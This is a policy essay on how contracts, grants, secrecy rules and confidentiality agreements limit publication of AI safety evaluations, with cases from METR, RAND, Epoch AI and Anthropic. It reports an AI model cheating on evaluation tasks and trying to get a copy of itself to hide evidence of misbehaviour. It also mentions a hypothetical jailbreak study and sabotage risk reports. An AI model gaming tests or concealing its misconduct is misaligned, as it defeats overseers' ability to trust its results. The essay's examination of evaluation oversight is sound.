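These reasons justify keeping the test secret, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the score. In July, CAISI published Mythos Preview's results on two cyber benchmarks without revealing how to attack anything. Britain's AISI has continued to publish scores for named American models, including OpenAI's newest, so a hostile government can still learn roughly what American officials are withholding. Publishing a score could do harm if it drew thieves to an unreleased model that nobody knew about, but that danger mostly disappears once the model is on sale.

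Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders also cannot compare a company's claim that its model is safe enough to release with the government's measurement. They cannot learn whether the NSA disagreed or find mistakes in the test. Members of Congress and cleared inspectors inside the government provide some check because they can read classified results, but they cannot discuss the details in public, and few of them could rerun a test.

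An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November added to suspicion of political influence. Two unnamed former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics feared the White House would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

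Nobody has produced evidence that an official changed a finding, and not all of the industry has wanted silence. OpenAI, for example, has called for a stronger and better-funded centre. Still, the centre now has less protection against interference than NIST's written rules suggest. An author can appeal a refusal to publish, but an informal instruction from the White House involves no formal refusal, and neither did the quiet shelving of the 2024 red-teaming report.

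Security is a good explanation for classifying the benchmark. It is a weaker explanation for the halt, because American models' cyber scores still appeared in a report on a Chinese model, and the halt continued for months after the order's August deadline. It is weakest for withholding the framework, because an unclassified document about who gets access, and on what terms, should contain little that an attacker could use, and officials could redact any passage that did.

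## Publication rules for government contractors and universities

Government scientists need their agency's approval to publish, and secrecy law binds anyone who tests models with classified material. For contractors and universities, publication rights depend mostly on the contract or grant that funds the work. Two teams can run the same test on the same model and have very different rights to publish the results, because one signed a contract with a clause restricting disclosure and the other accepted a grant without one.

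### The US defence clause

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, buys research under a rulebook called the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Its main rule on publication is clause 252.204-7000. Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release "any unclassified information" about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. There are three exceptions:

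- the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, has given "prior written approval"
- the information was already in the public domain
- the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research.

The clause covers far more than hazardous details. A score, a graph or a complaint about the quality of the test would count as information about the contract. Sending a draft to an outside expert for comments would count as a release.

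A contractor must ask for approval at least ten business days before the planned release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. A rule from the Department of Defense (2013) shortened this notice period from 45 days. The clause sets no deadline for the official's answer, lists no grounds for refusal and provides no appeal. An official can therefore block a paper by never replying, much as a manager at NIST can stop a report by never scheduling its release.

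Not every defence contract contains the disclosure clause. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* requires officials to insert it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information "that may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". That text took effect in February 2026 as part of a rewrite that was meant to remove unnecessary purchasing rules but kept the clause. In July 2026 the Department of War suspended a planned tightening of contractors' cybersecurity checks but did not change the clause's wording.

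The exception for fundamental research applies only if the project involves no "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that law or government policy requires contractors to protect. The contracting office must also settle the scope of the work with the contractor and whoever does the research, so a team cannot simply declare a study fundamental research after finishing it. The 2013 rule encourages officials to decide at the proposal stage, when researchers have the most bargaining power because they can still turn down the work.

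The same restriction applies to subcontractors. A university that helps a defence firm test a model has to send its request through the firm, which gives the firm a chance to read the paper first and delay it. The clause doesn't apply to Defense Department grants, and civilian agencies write their own terms. A company that builds tests for CAISI has whatever publication rights it negotiated with the Commerce Department.

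### The Defense Department's security review

A contracting officer may not know enough to tell whether a draft reveals something secret. The Department of Defense has a specialist office for this, the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. Its reviewers look for classified information, export-controlled information, and "controlled unclassified" information, which the government restricts even though it isn't secret. The department's FAQ on the process lists research and scientific papers among the things authors must submit.

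The rules are inconsistent about whether contractors need clearance to publish. The Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) leaves contractors' publications to separate rules on industrial security. The published answers tell current and former contractors to submit their work if they have had access to the department's information. The Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021) also describes review of the defence industry's work products as mandatory. A cautious contractor will therefore assume that its publications need clearance.

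Under the 2019 instruction, the department may withhold information for national security "or other legitimate governmental interest", and official releases should be consistent with its policies. Reviewers are supposed to clear papers by staff and students at military universities even when the author disagrees with official policy, provided that the author describes the policy accurately, reveals nothing protected and does not jeopardise the department's interests. The instruction gives other contractors no such assurance. The Commerce Department's 2008 order gives its own scientists clearer protection when they publish fundamental research.

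Authors can appeal to the Department of Defense's director of administration and management. Review times depend on the subject, the length of the text and the number of offices with an interest in it, so authors cannot count on a quick decision. The department advises authors not to sign with a publisher until the review is over. The duty to submit lasts for life, even if the information leaks. Classified information stays classified after a newspaper prints it, and the clause's public-domain exception covers only unclassified information.

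### Federally funded research centres

Some contractors, such as federally funded research and development centres, work much more closely with the government than others. A university, nonprofit or company runs each centre under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for US government purchases, has long given these centres access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship". Suppliers can accept this because the centres are not supposed to use what they learn to compete with them.

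In return, the centre has to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. Each agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor reviews the centre before renewing the agreement. The regulation also requires centres to work with "objectivity and independence". That is difficult for a centre that gets most of its income from one agency, because it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the agency even if nobody edits its reports.

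The arrangement still has advantages for AI testing. A centre's conflict rules would discourage business ties like those between SecureBio and the companies it assesses. Some centres, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, also have cleared staff and laboratories that few private evaluators could match. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluations that began there in July 2024, in which people asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for help with standard laboratory tasks such as growing and separating cells. Testing ordinary tasks in place of dangerous ones leaves a security reviewer with less to remove.

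RAND has run centres for the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. Its reports first go through RAND's own peer review. Many reports for defence sponsors then carry a note that gives the month in which researchers completed the work and states that the sponsor and the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review examined the report before release. Readers can use this note to work out how long after completion the report was published. Neither the note nor RAND's usual disclaimer, that a report does not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors, shows whether the reviewers asked for cuts.

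### RAND's study of AI and biological attacks

RAND left a good deal out of the report on its best-known AI test, although no public evidence suggests that a government sponsor demanded the omissions. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the chatbots of 2023 would help someone plan such an attack. They gave small teams seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an attack plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team used only the internet, and two others also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale for biological and operational feasibility.

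According to RAND's abstract, the models "did not measurably change the risk". AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, gives the figures in its summary of the study. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. The p-value for the overall difference was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

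If the researchers used a standard comparison of averages, these numbers have a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have raised scores by as much as three quarters of a point without the study detecting it. The results also depended heavily on who was in each team. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post that quotes the report at length, points out this weakness. Mouton and colleagues wanted future studies to use more models and more researchers.

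According to AI CERTs, the highest score in the study went to an extra team with experience of getting around models' safeguards, which complicates the reassuring result. One team's score proves little, but other participants complained that the models refused requests, gave wrong answers or stayed vague, and someone with that team's skills can overcome the refusals.

The published report is 24 pages long. It omits the attack plans and identifies the models only by letter. The information hazard easily justifies omitting the plans, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the models' names, as it was when AISI's first report identified models only by colour.

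The finding concerned models that developers have long since replaced. In 2025 two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued that the models of the time already increased the risk of biological weapons, and that earlier assessments had overestimated how much an attacker needs hands-on experience that nobody can put into words. Results from SecureBio's virology test supported their argument. Results from real laboratories have been less clear. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on work with viruses. About one in twenty completed the core sequence of tasks, and those with AI help did so no more often than those with only the internet.

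RAND's report has stayed more useful than a bare official statement would have, because it describes how small the teams were, how long they had and what help they got. Those details help readers see why a later study might reach a different result. If a ministry had announced only that "AI does not increase the risk of a biological attack", readers would have had nothing to re-examine when the models improved.

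### European contracts and British grants

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, also hires outside evaluators. In 2025 it invited bids for work worth about €9 million in total to help test models for risks, including chemical, biological and cyber risks. Under the Commission's standard service contract, the EU owns the results and the contractor must protect information marked as confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires everyone involved in applying the law to respect trade secrets and security interests.

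It is unclear whether the evaluation contracts give researchers any right to publish beyond the standard terms. If they do not, the Commission controls what the public learns from the tests it pays for. Because it owns the results, it could also publish them over a contractor's objections if it respected the developer's trade secrets. This is an advantage over arrangements that let the evaluator and developer agree to say nothing.

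AISI funds much of its outside research through grants. The British government's model grant agreement ordinarily leaves intellectual property with the recipient and gives the government a licence to use it. A grant holder should therefore have more freedom than a contractor whose customer owns the results. But ownership does not by itself give permission to publish, and a grant letter can require the recipient to show the funder a draft. It is unclear whether AISI requires this for hazardous work, such as research on defeating safeguards. AISI's work with security firms such as SpecterOps may come under different terms.

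### How American universities kept the right to publish

American universities owe their unusually strong position on publication to a dispute about the Soviet Union. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in *Physics Today*, traces the dispute to a 1976 report from a Pentagon advisory board. By the early 1980s, officials feared that Soviet engineers were learning too much from American science and wanted to restrict unclassified papers.

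The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study whether open research was leaking technology to the Soviet Union. The Corson report of 1982 found that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, but that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss. The panel thought the country would be safer staying ahead through open research than trying to hide what it knew. It wanted the government to leave most university research alone and classify the small part that needed secrecy.

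The panel also described a narrow grey area between the two, for research that met four conditions:

- the field was moving quickly from basic science to practical use
- the work had direct military applications
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term
- the United States was the only source of the information, or other countries that had it controlled it equally well.

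For such work, researchers would send a paper to the funding agency at the same time as to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not require them. Many of today's dangerous-capability tests would meet the first two conditions if another rival is substituted for the Soviet Union. The fourth condition is harder to meet, at least for models that anyone can download, because a laboratory in almost any country can run a similar test.

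President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, of September 1985, did not include a grey area between unrestricted and classified research. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) counts basic and applied research as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish it, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The White House (1985) promised that the products of fundamental research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive makes classification the means of control where national security requires it.

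This makes it harder for the government to impose secrecy. COGR, an association of research universities, explains that agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify work when they review a project, before funding it. A funder that dislikes the results of an unclassified study and wants to keep them secret has to show that the information meets the formal standard for classification. It cannot just ask for silence, as officials reportedly did with CAISI.

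The protection has limits. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The directive permits restrictions provided for by statute, including export control laws. Because it is an executive policy, any president could also withdraw it. None has, and the defence disclosure clause still relied on it in 2026.

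The directive's definition leaves open whether testing an AI model counts as fundamental research. AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces the Defense Department memorandum on fundamental research that the disclosure clause cites. Defence budgets separate basic research from applied research and later stages such as development and testing. The department treats basic research as fundamental whoever does it, and applied research as fundamental when a university does it on campus, with rare exceptions. A campus study of why safeguards fail, if funded as applied research, should therefore qualify. The same study done by a company probably would not, and neither would tests of a system the military was about to deploy, whoever ran them.

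### How a sponsor's veto can cost a university its exemption

Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology to other countries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. This would be a serious problem for laboratories that depend on foreign doctoral students, but the exemption for fundamental research normally covers their work.

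Under the Commerce Department's export rules, results are exempt only if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Suppose a company offers a laboratory $300,000 and an unreleased model, and asks for the right to approve any paper. If the university agrees, its researchers are no longer free to publish, so the results lose the exemption. The university then has to check them against the government's list of controlled technologies. If anything is on the list, a student from China may need a government licence to keep working with it.

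Research that loses the exemption is not automatically controlled. A table of refusal rates would probably need no licence, but tools for breaking into computers or methods for working with certain pathogens might. Accepting a veto over publication is therefore most likely to create a licence requirement for tests of dangerous capabilities, where sponsors are also most likely to want a veto.

A sponsor may still review a draft to check for confidential information it supplied, or to apply for a patent before publication, without affecting the exemption, because the researchers can publish everything else. The exemption covers only results, so any controls on a company's model weights still apply when a professor studies them. An informal promise can void the exemption just as a written clause can, so a researcher who privately assures a company that nothing will be published without its consent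 may lose the exemption without the university knowing.

A university that signs the defence disclosure clause without a written determination that the work is fundamental research has accepted a restriction on publication, even if an official later approves every paper.

### Openness policies

Many universities therefore refuse such terms in advance. Stanford's policy on openness in research, a prominent example, rules out research programmes that require secrecy, with limited exceptions, but allows a short delay so that a sponsor can comment on a manuscript or protect a patent. Under the policy, the university should have no reason at the outset to expect that the sponsor will try to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes.

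Research agreements usually give the sponsor 30 to 60 days for this review, sometimes with an extension for a patent application. After that, the researchers may publish even if the sponsor has not replied. Under the defence clause, they cannot publish until they receive permission, so the university's waiting period, though longer, gives them much more certainty about when they can publish.

Some universities do restricted work in a separate institution. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, runs Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded centre that does classified defence research away from the main campus. This lets ordinary teaching and student research stay open while giving the government access to the university's expertise.

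An openness policy protects researchers' right to publish but does not require them to publish. A professor who hopes to test a company's next model may leave out a result the company would dislike without being asked, and no contract office would notice. Researchers can also lose access because of the policy, since a company that insists on a non-disclosure agreement with a veto over publication can take its unreleased model to another evaluator.

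### The same study under three agreements

Suppose a university team discovers that a way of rephrasing harmful requests defeats the safeguards of three AI models. Across 600 requests, the share that the models answer rises from 3% to 40%. The team's draft names the models, explains the method and includes 20 working prompts. The table compares what happens to the draft under three kinds of funding. The comparison assumes that the defence contract contains the disclosure clause and that nobody has declared the work fundamental research.

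| | Open grant | Defence contract with the clause | Classified contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the draft | colleagues, journal reviewers, and the funder if the grant allows it to comment | the contracting officer, the office that commissioned the work and probably the security reviewers | cleared officials at the sponsoring agency |
| Who may refuse | the authors; a journal can reject the paper but cannot stop them from posting it | the contracting officer | the sponsoring agency |
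| What appears | probably the full paper without the 20 prompts | anything from the full paper to nothing | usually nothing, or a short unclassified summary |

Under the open grant, the team decides what is hazardous. It would probably warn the three developers first, give them a few weeks to respond, and share the working prompts only with vetted researchers. If the funder has 30 days to comment and receives the draft on 1 March, the team can publish on 31 March even if the funder objects.

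Under the defence contract, the team could ask on Monday 1 March for permission to publish two weeks later, but it could not publish until the contracting officer approved. The officer might approve the percentages but remove the models' names, for example because the armed forces use one of the three. While it waited, the team could not send the draft to an outside statistician. If the officer had determined in writing, before the first test, that the project was fundamental research, the clause would have let the team publish as freely as under the grant.

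Under the classified contract, the sponsor specifies in advance which kinds of information are secret. Industrial security rules also require the contractor to get clearance before releasing unclassified information about the contract. Stanford would not normally accept such work on campus, and most foreign students could not take part. But the team might get to test the models inside a military system, against threats that intelligence agencies consider realistic, and its findings would go directly to the people who could fix that system.

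A team that wants both kinds of evidence can develop the method on a downloadable model under the grant, publish it, and then repeat the test on the military system under contract. Only the contract work should need clearance. The team would have to agree on the boundary between the two in writing before it began, because the defence clause extends to "any program related to this contract" and a cautious official could read those words as covering the grant work too.

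## Confidentiality agreements between evaluators and AI companies

An outside evaluator who tests a company's unreleased model usually signs a non-disclosure agreement that requires the company's approval to publish, much as a defence contractor needs an official's approval. These agreements are often secret, so the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) are unusually useful.

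### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI calls the three excerpts "illustrative". Two refer to the evaluator as a "Supplier", while the third uses "Receiving Party" and "Researcher", so the excerpts probably come from more than one type of contract. A particular evaluator may therefore have accepted some of these terms but not others.

The agreement's definition of confidential information covers anything the evaluator learns through the work about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own "Work Product", so an evaluator's scores and written conclusions are confidential from the start, even if the evaluator designed the test. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that someone else was entitled to pass on.

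The clause on research publications adds a rule for "Non-Public Models", meaning any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not publicly released by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Such a model's outputs are confidential, and so is anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using it. In the imagined cyberattack test, this would cover the code the model wrote, the score of seven in ten, and the conclusion that the model gives attackers real help.

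The same clause lets evaluators use their work for research and academic publication, but only if the use is non-commercial and reveals nothing confidential without written permission. They must also submit the text for "review and approval in writing" before they publish it or show it to anyone, even if it contains nothing confidential. The published wording contains no deadline for OpenAI's answer, no list of acceptable reasons for refusal and no appeal, though other parts of the contract might. In these respects it closely resembles the US defence disclosure clause. An American university that signed it would risk losing the export-control exemption for the results.

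One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after the evaluator receives the information, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If OpenAI told an evaluator on 1 August 2025 how it trained a model, and also that the model deceived staff during an internal trial, the evaluator could probably discuss the deception on 1 August 2027, but the training method might still be a trade secret. The company will have decided whether to release the model long before then. The excerpts do not settle who decides which information qualifies as a trade secret.

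Under the same excerpt, an evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as the evaluator tries to limit the disclosure and lets the company take part in the proceedings. A court could therefore obtain a finding even if OpenAI had refused to let the evaluator publish it.

### What changes when the model is released

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published companies' answers to a survey about outside testing. OpenAI said that evaluators could publish without approval if they independently tested the released model, but that results from before the release still needed approval. An evaluator can therefore often avoid the approval process by waiting for the release and repeating the test.

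Some tests cannot be repeated in this way. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about risk. The public received only the final model. The table shows how the published terms and the survey answers seem to apply to each kind of evidence.

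| Evidence | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the version that the public will get | needs approval | free if the evaluator repeats the test on the public version |
| Scores for an early snapshot or a version without safeguards | needs approval | still needs approval, because that version remains non-public |
| Raw chain of thought | needs approval | probably still needs approval |
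| What the company disclosed about training or internal incidents | needs approval | needs approval for up to two years, or longer for trade secrets |

Release therefore helps least with tests of versions without safeguards, which often provide the best evidence of dangerous capabilities.

Evaluators can also test a model without any help from its developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels three of them "No company involvement". All three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Every report on an American model involved a partnership with the model's developer.

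Other companies' terms are less well documented. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several developers in November, relying largely on the developers' own statements. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review that could lead to redactions. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and its own staff wrote the reports. The Chinese company Z.ai said evaluators could publish without approval after release. This answer deserves little weight because in July the company, then called Zhipu AI, had ticked four different arrangements at once, two of which involved company review.

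### What METR took out of its reports

METR's report on GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in a comment on the online forum LessWrong:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

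Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a report of this kind. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute mistakenly states that METR published "the full report". The mistake is easy to make because the list of redactions is in a forum comment.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Readers cannot see the exact questions, so they cannot judge how much reassurance the answers provide. For instance, a company could truthfully deny training a model on a particular test even if it had trained the model on very similar questions. METR also used GPT-5's reasoning to conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and longer extracts would have helped sceptical readers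 check this. The checklist would be of little use to an attacker, so its wording was more likely withheld for confidentiality than for safety.

OpenAI requested a more revealing cut to METR's review of safety tests on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. METR published the review in October 2025. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had trained it further to see whether a malicious user could push it past OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR reviewed this method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One of the urgent ones was to set out clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capabilities, but did not share them.

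In discussing this recommendation, METR originally pointed out differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR did so and disclosed in a footnote that this was its only material edit.

The reference would have given readers some idea of how OpenAI's text changed between the draft and the published version. If the draft contained criteria that the final paper left out, OpenAI withdrew information that outsiders could have used to hold it to its own rules. If the draft was vaguer than the final paper, METR's advice brought some improvement. Readers now cannot tell which happened, or whether the change was trivial. Information hazard is a weak explanation for the cut, especially since the model was already public when METR made it. An ordinary reason to keep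 drafts private is that people write more freely when nobody will quote their early versions.

The post published after the review still includes METR's criticism that OpenAI has not released clear criteria, and METR counts the recommendation as only partly addressed. This probably explains why METR's table adds up to eight implemented recommendations, while OpenAI counted nine.

The clearest description of the review process is in METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, but METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and not judge its conclusions about risk (METR, 2026). The involvement of communications staff raises some doubt about this, because part of their job is to protect the company's image. But METR reports that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone, and the published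 text is unflattering. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR also reported that, in incidents OpenAI had shared with it, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A company that used its review to remove embarrassing findings would probably have cut some of these.

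METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

There is less evidence about other evaluators. OpenAI names Apollo Research's report on o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the work it reviewed before publication, but does not describe any changes. It is unclear whether Apollo or Irregular has published its own terms. All of these examples are reports that companies allowed to be published, so they cannot show how often a company has blocked one.

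### How METR keeps companies' secrets

Evaluators who sign these agreements also have to prevent leaks. METR's policy, which it described in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only particular staff can see. The levels cover information about non-public models, METR's relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding. Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level so that nobody has to remember it.

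When a company provides a non-public model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on that evaluation can use the model or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. These precautions limit the damage from a leak, but they probably also mean that fewer colleagues can spot a mistake in the analysis.

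New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Even a truthful denial can reveal confidential information. If an employee tells a journalist that METR has no access to new models from four companies, then declines to comment on a fifth, the journalist can guess that METR has access to a new model from the fifth.

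METR also limits what staff may say about AI companies. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests, but they must base such comments on public information. Outside official communications, METR also asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to a certain ability. Listeners could easily mistake such a claim for inside knowledge. These limits prevent some of the outsiders who know most about unreleased models from correcting public misunderstandings, whether people are too worried or not worried enough.

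These precautions did not prevent two security incidents in 2026. In March an attacker stole an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. A METR researcher had put an AI-written app on a personal server, and a flaw in the app had silently turned off its login check, so the attacker was able to get the key by asking an AI agent on the server for it. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 in charges on public models. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests often use models heavily and produce strange errors. The researcher had no access to sensitive information.

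In May METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of its unpublished test data. The database was meant to cover only public models, but it also held some data from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR (2026) believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

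The May incident supports the companies' argument that evaluators need strict security, since METR sorted information carefully and sensitive data still ended up in the wrong database. The March theft also gives an idea of how much free access can be worth. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but a developer had given it the $600,000 in credits.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

An agreement can also hide who paid for a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

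Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set after OpenAI announced o3, so nobody could have used it to check o3's score at the time of the announcement. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked for permission before the benchmark's November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

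More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The Decoder, citing a forum post, reported that they did not know about OpenAI's role and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Their own non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems. Epoch's contract with OpenAI prevented it from naming the company but allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch did not do so systematically, and many of them did not know that any AI company was involved.

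Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of making o3 look closer to human-level intelligence than it was. Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained o3 on the problems, but he did not show that it had. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised for the lack of transparency and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. A verbal promise is hard for outsiders to check. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many trial versions of a model and keeping the methods that do best.

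Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. This addresses the main problem, that readers had no reason to treat the o3 score with extra caution. METR's reports, by contrast, include a note on independence mentioning the non-disclosure agreement. But the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 still make an agreement's terms confidential, so another evaluator might need permission to explain who owns its test.

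### Approval as a veto

OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check the facts. The Frontier Model Forum also cites security, and argues that evaluators should receive only the information they need, and only after showing they can protect it. METR also considers it reasonable for companies to check that a report does not accidentally reveal their intellectual property. Companies can share more technical detail with an evaluator when they know the evaluator will not pass it on. Without such an assurance, OpenAI might not have told METR about its internal incidents.

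Critics can accept all of this and still object that the right to approve a report lets the company veto it. Protecting a trade secret requires the power to remove certain passages. Checking the facts requires only a chance to comment, since the evaluator can correct mistakes and the company can publish a reply if they still disagree. A security flaw may justify a delay while the company fixes it. None of these reasons requires the power to block a whole report, but the published clause gives OpenAI that power.

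METR's experience suggests that OpenAI has so far used its power over METR's reports lightly. But METR's protection is an informal understanding, which new staff or a more damaging finding could strain. This understanding would face a harder test if METR concluded, just before a launch, that a model had crossed a danger threshold that OpenAI said it had not reached. OpenAI's interest in credible evaluations might persuade it to let METR publish, but the company would have much more to lose than it did with the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

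OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators' reports describe the system tested, the methods used to get its best performance, the budget, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. The recommendations are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". For non-public models, the contract lets OpenAI decide whether such a concern justifies withholding something, so an evaluator can follow the recommendations only as far as OpenAI allows.

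Confidentiality terms can be narrower, like the time-limited sponsor reviews that American universities accept. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies received a draft for notice a week before publication but had no right to approve it. A similar clause for pre-release tests could give the company a fixed period to remove its own technical details, while leaving the conclusions to the evaluator.

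Such a clause would still have to deal with conclusions that are themselves confidential. A warning about an unreleased model reveals to competitors that the model exists and what it can do. A company could reasonably ask the evaluator to keep the model's name out of the public report until launch. After launch, the company would have much less reason to withhold a conclusion about what the model can do, even if the evaluator reached it by testing a version the company never released to the public.

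## Redacted reports and who checks the redactions

When an AI developer assesses the risks of its own models, it often writes two versions of the report. Staff and perhaps a few outsiders read the complete version, and the public gets a copy with passages removed. Readers of the public copy can see at best where the gaps are, not whether a missing sentence described a training method or a failed test. Because the developer chooses what to cut, the report is believable only if someone else reads both versions or takes over the writing, or if a law limits what the developer may remove.

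### METR's 2025 review of both versions

Anthropic tried using an outside reader in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR, the outside reader.

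METR began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small team the complete draft, the planned cuts and the wording that would replace them. Anthropic asked the team to comment publicly on the cuts as well as on the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
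- Balance: whether the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
- Materiality: whether any cut affects a point on which METR disagrees with the report.

The cuts were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic gave two reasons for them, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that the missing material fell under these reasons and found the cuts justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred. Readers of the public copy could not check this because they had no way to see an unmarked cut.

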